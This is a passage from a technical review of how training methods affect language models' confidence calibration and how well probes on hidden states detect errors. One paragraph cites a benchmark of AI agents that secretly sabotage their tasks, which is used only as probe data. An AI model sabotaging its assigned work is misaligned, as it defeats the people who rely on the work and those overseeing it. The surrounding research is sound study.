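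Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Efficient implementations of the ordinary loss avoid storing the full table of logits, but many don't support smoothing. For 8,192 tokens of Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation with smoothing needed 28,000 megabytes for the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that supports smoothing, needs 1,164 megabytes and runs faster.

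### More diverse features or tighter clusters

Huang and colleagues also argue that smoothing gives a language model more diverse features, which would be good news for a probe. It sits badly with the tight clusters that smoothing produces in image classifiers. Their argument starts from a result by Oh and colleagues about fine-tuned models on new kinds of data. Under certain assumptions, calibration error on the new data is at most the error on the training data plus several terms, one of which is

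$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\tilde\Sigma$ their covariance after rescaling each one, and $\sigma_{\min}$ its smallest singular value. That value is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others, so more independent features give a better guarantee. Huang and colleagues then prove that smoothing is equivalent to finding the most probable output distribution under a prior that favours no token. They cite work in which a similar type of estimate separates examples better, and conclude that smoothing can lead to more diverse features.

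The conclusion doesn't follow from these steps. The prior in the proof concerns the output probabilities, not the hidden states. The bound shows that independent features would guarantee a low error, but a model can have a low error without them. The proof also isn't specific to language, so the same reasoning would predict more diverse features in image classifiers, where researchers have measured tighter clusters. Huang and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but did not measure features.

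Even so, diverse features and tight clusters can occur together in a language model. If an image network with ten classes and 512 activations collapses completely, its activations vary in only nine directions and $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero. In a language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,304 activations, every hidden state could sit exactly at the centre of its token's cluster while the centres still varied in all 2,304 directions. These features would be diverse by the measure in the bound, but useless for detecting errors within a cluster, because any two contexts in which the model predicts the same token would have the same hidden state.

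Language data may also limit collapse. Two contexts followed by the same token usually have different true next-token distributions, and smoothing preserves most of that difference in the average target. A model that sees each context only a few times has to learn those differences to predict well.

Two measurements on models tuned with and without smoothing would settle the disagreement. The smallest singular value of the covariance, computed over many tokens, would test the claim about diversity. The spread of hidden states around the mean for their next token, relative to the distance between means, would test for collapse. Neither would show directly whether errors become harder to read. To test that, a researcher could train a probe to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones on all the MMLU questions where it chose the letter B.

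A brief search found no study that trains correctness probes on language models with matched hard and soft targets. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead uses a probe's output as a soft label for training a model's stated confidence.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

For models that reason at length before answering, Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three training methods on the same mathematics problems. They started each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been through instruction tuning:

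- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions by a teacher with 32 billion parameters. The targets were hard, and the researchers kept only solutions with a correct final answer.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward if the final answer was correct. There was no target for individual tokens.
- In on-policy distillation, the model also wrote its own solutions, and the teacher supplied soft targets for each token.

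The confidence score uses the $k=20$ most probable next tokens, a set written $\mathcal{V}_k$:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_k} \ln p(v)$$

A higher score is supposed to mean more confidence, because a concentrated output leaves little probability for most of the 20 tokens. If all 20 have a probability of 0.05, the score is 3.0, the lowest possible. If one token has 0.9 and the other 19 share the rest equally, it is 5.0. But if two tokens have almost 0.5 each and the other 18 have one in a million each, it is 12.5, although the model is undecided. The score depends mainly on how improbable the lower-ranked tokens are, and a training target can change that without changing how sure the model is of its first choice.

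Li and colleagues first computed the score before any reasoning, at the first token of the response. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many sampled solutions was correct, and used AUROC to measure how well the score ranked solved problems above unsolved ones. The table gives the results for two years of AIME, a difficult school competition; the easier AMC contest; and MATH500, a larger set of 500 problems.

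| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.464 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.644 |

On-policy distillation did best on average, but most of these figures are imprecise. The distilled model solved 9 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so its AUROC on that benchmark has a standard error of about 0.11. MATH500 provides much stronger evidence, and the distilled model clearly outperformed the starting model there.

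After reinforcement learning, the model's difficulty score has an AUROC below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so it consistently ranks problems the wrong way. Reversing the score would give an average AUROC of 0.680, higher than that of any other model in the table. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a model's assessment of difficulty, but a low AUROC for a fixed score doesn't mean that the model lacks information about difficulty, because training a probe would set the correct direction.

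After supervised fine-tuning, the model was somewhat more confident in correct solutions than in incorrect ones throughout its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, its confidence in the two was indistinguishable at first but clearly different later. After distillation, it began with more confidence in correct solutions but later became more confident in incorrect ones.

These patterns affect how useful confidence is for choosing among finished solutions. The next table shows average accuracy (%) on the four benchmarks for a majority vote over all sampled solutions and for a vote among the most confident 10%.

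| Training | All solutions | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Scoring only the first 60% of each solution raised the distilled model's result from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the result of voting over all solutions. Part of this shortfall may come from having fewer votes, since a random tenth of the solutions would also give a less reliable majority. The plots of confidence over time are better evidence for the reversal.

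One possible cause of the reversal is that the teacher's soft targets describe how a text is likely to continue, whether or not the text is correct. In on-policy distillation, the teacher often has to continue the student's mistaken reasoning. Once a solution has reached a wrong result, the next steps may be very predictable, and the student learns to predict them with high confidence. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model saw only solutions with a correct final answer. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

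The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft targets, because supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation also differ in whose text the model trains on and in whether that text leads to a correct answer. The distillation also used a loss designed for teachers and students with different tokenizers, so the student may not have learned the teacher's exact probability for each token. Two more models would help separate these factors. One would learn from the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own solutions, and the other from tokens sampled from the teacher at each step of the student's solutions.

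All the scores in this study come from next-token probabilities. Late in the reasoning, the distilled model tends to be more confident in incorrect solutions than in correct ones, but its hidden states may still separate the two.

### Teachers that have seen the answer

In another version of on-policy distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees a worked solution, an example or feedback on the answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects verbalised confidence, here a number that the model writes after its answer. The extra information can justify the teacher's high confidence, but the student learns to write the same high number without that information. If the student solves half the problems by itself and the teacher solves 95% with help, the student's confidence target is close to 0.95 instead of 0.5. This is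 an extreme case of the overconfident teacher described earlier.

The loss in this method is the reverse KL divergence, which measures the distance between student and teacher on tokens that the student considers likely:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p^t) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p^t_k}$$

Reverse KL penalises a student heavily for giving probability to tokens that the teacher rates as nearly impossible, and only lightly for omitting some of the teacher's alternatives. A student can therefore reduce this loss by becoming more certain than its teacher. In pretraining, Busbridge and colleagues found that reverse KL gave a higher loss on real text than the usual forward KL, 2.70 compared with 2.42.

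Average stated confidence rose, for example from 0.897 to 0.972 for Qwen3-8B on science questions after training with worked examples. Accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues write that such training makes overconfidence worse, but the gap shrank in all eight of their comparisons, which cover two models, two training methods and two kinds of task.

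The effect on error ranking was mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. On tool-calling tasks, this share fell from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.351 to 0.503 for Olmo-3-7B. Ties probably explain most of Qwen3-8B's fall, since its average confidence was 0.996 and nearly every answer must have received the same number. For tied answers, any remaining evidence of error has to come from the token probabilities or the hidden states.

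## Whether language models' hidden states know more than their outputs say

Several studies from 2026 probe language models' hidden states for evidence of error that the models' outputs don't show. Saying that a hidden state "knows" something here means only that a probe can recover it. None of these studies compares hard targets with soft ones, but they indicate roughly how much existing models' hidden states and outputs disagree, and which comparisons exaggerate the disagreement.

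### Three outputs that can disagree

Researchers compare probes with three kinds of output: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among several sampled answers, and verbalised confidence. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives a probability of 0.4 to the reply "Canberra", 0.4 to longer sentences that name Canberra, and 0.2 to "Sydney". The short reply has a token probability of 0.4, about 80% of sampled answers agree on Canberra, and the model may write that it is 95% sure. A probe that outputs 0.8 agrees with the samples but not with the token probability or the stated confidence.

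Token probabilities include uncertainty about wording. Sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing removes this uncertainty, but it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Verbalised confidence is text that the model generates, so it depends on the instructions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single prompt template, although the wording affects the result. A different prompt may therefore shrink a gap between a probe's estimate and verbalised confidence.

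Verbalised confidence may also track something other than correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models gave an answer and a confidence, and later decided whether to pass the answer on to a user. The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, while recalibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. Miao and Ungar found that the direction a linear probe uses for accuracy is nearly orthogonal to the direction behind verbalised confidence. Scores along the two directions can still be correlated, because their covariance is $w_a^\top\Sigma\,w_c$, where $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states. This can be large even when $w_a^\top w_c$ is zero.

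The main weakness of sampling is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on a benchmark about AI agents that secretly sabotage their tasks. The model gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the items, and agreement among the samples ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.560. A trained confidence estimator reached 0.665, but it adds small trainable matrices to the frozen model, so it is more flexible than a probe. Ordinary probes may not help much with repeated errors, since a linear probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* failed to detect consistently wrong answers.

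### Forecasts before and after reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model that its developers trained from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The model reads a question about a future event, usually with some news articles, reasons in writing, and ends with a short answer and a probability. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, but the probabilities it gave averaged about 50%.

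The researchers trained probes on all 36 layers at seven points, from just before the reasoning to its end. Before the model started to reason, the probes already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, with the best results in layers 19 to 24. That matches the AUROC of the probability the model writes at the end.

An early probe can only rank questions, because all forecasts for a question start from the same prompt and hidden states and so get the same score, whether right or wrong. It could, for example, detect whether the articles contain the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, and 26% to 33% when they did not. At rates of 90% and 30%, an overall accuracy of 37% implies that about one prompt in nine contains the answer. A perfect detector of such prompts would predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.63, so this cue can explain only part of the 0.76.

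The output can also help predict, before the model reasons, whether it will be right. The researchers made a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer at once, without reasoning. Its average stated confidence for each question hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). They also divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over candidate answers. After normal reasoning, it was right on 56%, 39% and 13% of the questions, from the narrowest spread to the widest. These three figures alone give an AUROC of about 0.71. The models differ in size, but the comparison suggests that much of the information the early probe finds is also available from the output.

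At the end of the reasoning, the probe and the model's written probabilities ranked forecasts equally well, so the probe's advantage was in calibration. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Training the probe requires labelled forecasts, and a developer who has them could correct the written probabilities directly. The probe's lower ECE is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the outputs.

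Other models in the same paper did show a gap in ranking. The maths results cover 580 attempts at 145 competition problems.

| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Output AUROC | Probe ECE | Output ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 (stated) | 0.054 | 0.287 (stated) |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 (stated) | 0.102 | 0.255 (stated) |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.894 | 0.752 (tokens) | 0.083 | 0.270 (tokens, rescaled) |
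| Qwen3-8B with confidence training, maths | 0.929 | 0.865 (tokens) | 0.143 | 0.125 (stated, rescaled) |

The written reasoning sometimes contained a draft answer or probability, which could unfairly help a probe. When the researchers removed such cases, the AUROC advantage for GLM-4.5-Air was still 0.110, with a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

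The GLM comparisons use only stated confidence, so token probabilities might close some of the gap. The maths comparison includes them, and the probe still did better. But the token score covers the whole response, including many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled problems, while rescaling a single score can't improve how it ranks answers. A classifier trained on several output features would be a stricter baseline.

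*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports a similar gap between probes and stated confidence in five open models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters. After the model had answered, the best probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on maths and 0.15 on logic, and a lower ECE by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively. These comparisons also leave out token probabilities.

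### Errors placed in the text

Some of the highest probe scores come from experiments in which the researchers insert the error themselves. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and had the model continue. They then trained a linear probe to tell altered contexts from unaltered ones.

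The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The best probe detected the alteration with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997. The best output signal, from a set that included token entropy and log probability, reached between 0.574 and 0.694. When asked for a confidence score, the models used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

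The same probes were no better than chance at predicting which alterations would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues call this a dissociation between detecting an error and predicting failure. But every problem in this comparison had an altered context, and the probes had learned to give all altered contexts a high score. The result therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack evidence of failure. Testing that would require a probe trained on whether the final answer is right. There were also at most 25 new failures to predict, because Qwen3-4B solved only about 25 of the 86 unaltered problems (29.1%).

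Part of the near-perfect detection may come from the numbers in the text. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, a probe on the embedding layer had an AUROC of about 0.91. That layer only looks up a vector for each token, so the probe could use which tokens occurred but not whether the arithmetic was right. With only the last token's activations, the AUROC was 0.5 at the embedding layer and about 0.9 at the next layer, which means that this next layer brings the information to the last token. However, probes trained on four kinds of alteration detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model, which supports a more general signal.

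Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, also supplied the answers. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their weights compressed to 4 bits, on four sets of 400 true and false items. A linear probe on the best layer had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.915 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and up to 1.000 on simple true and false statements about topics such as capital cities and chemical symbols. Compression evidently doesn't prevent a probe from reading this information, although the study had no uncompressed model for comparison.

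A small neural network's AUROC never differed from the linear probe's by more than 0.01. With about 80 test items per dataset, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the study can't detect small differences between the two probes. It does rule out a large benefit from this kind of nonlinear probe.

Methods based on sampled answers stayed near chance, with AUROCs of at most 0.541. The design makes this almost inevitable, because a question that appears once with a true answer and once with a false one has the same prompt both times. Agreement among answers sampled from that prompt doesn't depend on which answer the benchmark attached. Aiersilan recognises this and doesn't treat the result as a weakness of sampling in general. The probes judged whether a given statement was true, which is different from predicting the model's own mistakes.

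### Probes compared with rescaled outputs

Shi and colleagues compared two probes on Qwen3.5-9B with four output scores. The probes read the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer. The output scores were the model's stated confidence, agreement among five samples, the entropy of the sampled answers, and a score the paper calls computed confidence. The table gives ECE and Brier score before and after Platt scaling.

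| Score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 → 0.072 | 0.198 → 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 → 0.039 | 0.202 → 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 → 0.020 | 0.235 → 0.198 |
| Agreement | 0.130 → 0.037 | 0.222 → 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 → 0.025 | 0.663 → 0.189 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 → 0.016 | 0.255 → 0.187 |

After rescaling, all four output scores had a lower ECE than either probe, yet the linear probe had the best Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. If $n_b$ of the $N$ answers share each confidence value $c_b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ is their accuracy and $\bar y$ the overall accuracy, the Brier score equals

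$$\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\ \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

Resolution is high when the score sorts answers into groups with very different accuracy. The last term depends only on accuracy, so the linear probe's better resolution must offset its miscalibration. Its miscalibration term is at least about the square of its ECE, or 0.005, and removing it would lower the Brier score from 0.184 to about 0.179 or less. Stated confidence, by contrast, has one of the lowest ECEs after rescaling but the highest Brier score. However, the linear probe beats computed confidence by only 0.003, which is weak evidence for hidden knowledge.

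A low ECE after rescaling can also be misleading when the data come from several tasks. If a score of 0.7 corresponds to 90% accuracy on one dataset and 50% on another of the same size, the pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE within each dataset is 0.2. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the output scores of other models reduced the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, while the ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

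Stricter controls leave a small advantage for probes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compares probes with the answer text, the difficulty of the task, a separate text encoder and the model's own logit gap. As the offset correction described earlier suggests, most of the apparent hidden knowledge was already in that logit gap. The probes' remaining advantage, which no correction of the output could recover, was between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its subtitle.

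### Layer, pooling, capacity and labels

A probe is itself a classifier, and its calibration depends on how it was trained. A probe with many weights and few training examples can separate those examples almost perfectly and become overconfident on new ones, regardless of how confident the language model is.

**Pooling.** The forecasting study combined the hidden states $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a text in three ways. One probe used their plain average, and a second used a weighted average with weights learned during training. The third, a covariance probe, computed

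$$\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

where the rows of $X$ are the hidden states and the learned matrices $L$ and $R$ project each one onto a few directions. This multiplies pairs of projections at every token, so the probe can detect directions that are active together. It could solve the earlier example in which an answer is wrong when two activations have opposite signs. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the weighted average ranked forecasts about as well as the covariance probe but was persistently overconfident. The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21.

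Probes usually worked best on middle layers. Aiersilan's linear probes peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral on the natural-language datasets, and at layers 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* sampled every eighth layer and usually found the best calibration at layers 16 to 24. The best layer for ranking can differ from the best layer for calibration. For Qwen3-14B on logic questions, a probe fitted after the answer had its highest AUROC at layer 32 (0.80, against 0.78 at layer 16), but also its highest ECE there (0.24, against 0.17). A researcher who selects layers by ECE may therefore underestimate how much evidence of error a model contains.

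**Capacity and labels.** The same paper fits some probes to soft values instead of right-or-wrong labels. A first probe learns from ordinary labels to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer. Its output $t_i$ for each question, a number between 0 and 1, becomes the target for a second probe, which sees only the hidden state from before the answer. The second probe's output $\hat c_i$ minimises

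$$\sum_i(\hat c_i-t_i)^2$$

The method distills one probe into another and doesn't change the language model. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over five models, of probes that read the hidden state before the answer. Ridge regression is a linear fit that penalizes large weights.

| Probe and labels | Factual | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, right or wrong | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
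| Ridge regression, right or wrong | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| Ridge regression, soft values | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |
| Neural network, right or wrong | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.461 |
| Neural network, soft values | 0.337 | 0.397 | 0.492 |

With the same hidden states, changing the labels reduced the ECE of ridge regression by a quarter to almost a half. Soft values also improved ranking in the main experiment, raising AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on maths. The probes that could read the hidden state after the answer reached 0.756, 0.722 and 0.668. Soft values probably help because the first probe's output varies less than right-or-wrong labels do, so the second probe needs fewer examples to find the pattern.

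The neural network probes had much worse ECE here, but Aiersilan found that they matched linear probes on AUROC, and Shi and colleagues found that the neural network had the lower ECE. These results are compatible because a flexible probe can rank answers well while being far too confident, and the degree of overconfidence depends on the number of examples and the safeguards against overfitting.

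### Uncertainty or question difficulty

A probe can score well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and gets nine answers right on the first and one on the second. A probe that gives the same high score to every answer to the first question and the same low score to every answer to the second has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either question.

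A question may be hard for all models or only for a particular one. If a probe detects only general difficulty, a probe on another model's hidden states should predict the first model's errors equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this on full benchmark test sets. On factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states had only a small advantage over probes on a separate text-embedding model. On maths they had no advantage, even over probes on another language model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned to predict correctness. When they saw only the question, Qwen and Llama models predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own.

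These tests can miss evidence that is specific to one model. Two models often succeed and fail on the same questions, and on those questions, general difficulty is enough to predict whether a model answers correctly. Questions that only one model gets right would better distinguish model-specific evidence from general difficulty.

Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, answer length and token probabilities. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. At least in these models, some of the information a probe picks up is about the particular attempt.

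The distinction matters because soft targets could damage one kind of evidence and spare the other. In the two-question example, a probe that also ranked the answers within each question perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.99 instead of 0.90. If soft targets erased all the evidence about individual answers, the AUROC would fall only to 0.90, which would still look high. A comparison of hard and soft targets should therefore report the AUROC within questions as well as overall.

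### Transfer to new tasks

Probes transfer best to similar tasks, and their ranking transfers better than their calibration. In the forecasting study, the main probe's ECE rose from 0.044 on ordinary test questions to 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Stated confidence had a higher ECE on both the sports questions (0.089) and the Al Jazeera questions (0.178). The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* kept its ranking when it was moved from factual questions to the maths set MATH-500, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

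With 500 training examples, the soft-value probes on Mistral-Nemo-12B had an average ECE of 0.175 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.252 on another dataset of the same kind. Soft values brought no consistent benefit when probes were transferred between factual, logical and mathematical questions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reviews earlier work that also found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but fail between very different ones.

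A probe trained on right-or-wrong labels may learn to detect the model's own judgement of its answer instead of the answer's correctness, because the two usually agree. Successful transfer doesn't rule this out. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where the model's judgement was wrong, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected. A direction fitted to self-judgement transferred between maths and factual recall in every model, whereas the direction fitted to actual correctness did worse than chance in the same tests.

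In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* likewise found that the probe's score changed with the answer the model kept. If soft targets make a model less likely to endorse its own answers, they could change a probe's score without changing how well the hidden states indicate whether those answers are right.

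## Training outputs to be calibrated, and what changes inside

When a language model's hidden states reveal more about its errors than its stated confidence does, developers can train the model to state its confidence more accurately. This training may improve the model's internal estimate of whether it is right, or it may only teach the model to report an estimate that a probe could already recover. The difference matters to anyone who relies on probes, because changing the estimate also changes what a probe can read.

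Calibrated output doesn't show whether training gave a model a new internal estimate of its uncertainty or taught it to report one it already had, because researchers can produce calibrated output without training the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It then added a vector to the model's activations, scaled so that the model's stated confidence would match the probe's estimate on average. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence by a factor of four to seven, using information that was already in the model's hidden states.

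### What a probe would show before and after training

A direct test requires fitting one probe to the original model and a new one to the fine-tuned model. Running the original probe on the fine-tuned model is also informative, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and hidden units usually keep their roles, unlike in two networks trained separately.

| What training changed | Original probe on the trained model | New probe on the trained model |
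|---|---|---|
| Only the reporting | As good as before | As good as before |
| How the hidden states encode the estimate | Worse | As good as before |
| The estimate itself | Could go either way | Better or worse than before |

Even if the new probe reaches a higher AUROC, training may only have made existing evidence easier to read. If a nonlinear probe on the original model already reached that AUROC, the evidence was present before training.

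Both models should read the same responses, with the same right-or-wrong labels, because training also changes a model's answers and therefore its errors. The probe also has to read a token well before the stated confidence. Just before the model writes the number, its last hidden state determines the probability of each digit, so a probe there would improve even if the model had only learned to report its confidence better.

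### Calibration rewards

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model only for a correct final answer. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, this reward carries no information about how confident the model should be. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, therefore had the model write a confidence $p$ after its answer and used the reward

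$$r = \begin{cases}2p-p^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

This is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$2pq-p^2 = q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $p$ equals $q$, the probability that its answer is right. It also rises with $q$, so the model can't gain by giving poor answers and reporting low confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* instead bases its reward on the logarithmic scoring rule, which in its basic form gives $\ln p$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. The average is also highest at $p=q$, but the penalty for confident mistakes is much larger, and a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points instead of 0.98.

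After Guo, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, its average stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 0.345 to 0.358. The correlation between the model's confidence on a question and the share of its sampled answers that were right rose from 0.180 to 0.524, so training did more than lower confidence uniformly.

The paper's ECE of 0.383 for the original model conflicts with the gap of 0.524 between the model's average confidence and its accuracy, because ECE can't be smaller than that gap. After training, the pooled ECE was 0.049, but the model was still underconfident on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (ECE 0.211), and overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA (ECE 0.164).

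The same kind of reward failed in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. In the longest run with Qwen3-14B, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned these runs only lightly. The formula above suggests another, which is that the incentive for calibration was weak. Lowering every confidence from 0.92 to an accuracy of 0.75 would raise the average reward by only $0.17^2$, or about 0.03, compared with about 0.27 for the same correction in the Llama model. Both gains are small next to the $2p$, or about 1.8 points, for getting an answer right.

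*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* identifies another weakness of this approach. The model samples its confidence as text, so the calibration loss has no direct gradient and can act only through the reward for the whole response. The paper proposes a differentiable readout of confidence instead.

Models trained with *Rewarding Doubt* also became better calibrated on tasks they had not trained on, which the paper describes as a sign of "general confidence awareness". But a model that already had a general estimate of its own confidence, and only learned to report it, would show the same transfer.

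Guo, Gu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that training draws on what the model already has. They approximate one training step by

$$\pi'(z\mid x)\propto\pi(z\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(z)}$$

where $\pi(z\mid x)$ is the probability of response $z$ to question $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Such a step makes some responses more likely and others less, but it can't create a response that had zero probability. This rules out very little, because a softmax gives every possible text some probability. The argument therefore can't show whether the model's estimate of its own accuracy is old or new.

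### Hidden states before and after training

Guo, Gu and colleagues also compared the hidden states. Besides the model that states a confidence, they trained one to write an explicit uncertainty marker while it reasons. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If $q$ is the chance of being right and using the marker doesn't affect the answer, the marker gives a higher expected score when $3.5q > 7q-2$, which is when $q$ is below about 57%.

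Their measure of similarity was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues used to compare layers of image networks. Here it shows how closely the original and the trained model agree on which responses are similar, judging by their hidden states at a chosen token. It is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In its common linear form, with one model's hidden states as the rows of $X$, the other's as the rows of $Y$, and every column centered on zero, it is

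$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA at the confidence tokens stayed close to 1 in every layer after confidence training, but CKA at the marker fell progressively in the late layers after marker training. The size of the update doesn't explain the difference, because the weights changed by similar amounts and in similar parts of the two models. Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the original model already had, while the marker requires a new internal state.

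The CKA similarity between hidden states before and after training is a weak guide to readability, because it mostly reflects the directions in which the states vary most. Suppose the states vary along ten independent directions with a variance of 1 each, and along an eleventh with a variance of 0.1. Only the eleventh separates right answers from wrong ones. If training erases that direction, a probe drops to chance, but CKA is still 0.9995. If training instead keeps all eleven and adds an unrelated direction with a variance of 5, CKA falls to 0.53, although a newly trained probe is as accurate as before.

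The confidence-trained model illustrates the first problem. The geometry of its hidden states at the confidence tokens stayed almost the same, yet it now writes very different numbers. A small change in the hidden states can evidently change the output a lot.

A baseline in the same study gives more direct evidence about readability. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained an error detector on the hidden states of the original model. It flagged 85.6% of the wrong answers, and 88.9% of the answers it flagged were wrong. After training, the model's marker appeared with 88.3% of the wrong answers, and 79.9% of the answers with a marker were wrong. The 79.9% is lower than the detector's 88.9% partly because the trained model had an error rate of 52.8%, compared with 72.6% for the original. Much of the evidence that the marker expresses therefore seems to have been readable before training.

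Training also made the model use the marker much more often. Across the factual datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from about 46% to 82%, and the share of right answers with one rose from 3% to 36%. As a binary score, the marker had an AUROC of 0.71 before training and 0.73 after. The AUROC improved more on held-out questions like those used in training, from 0.57 to 0.71.

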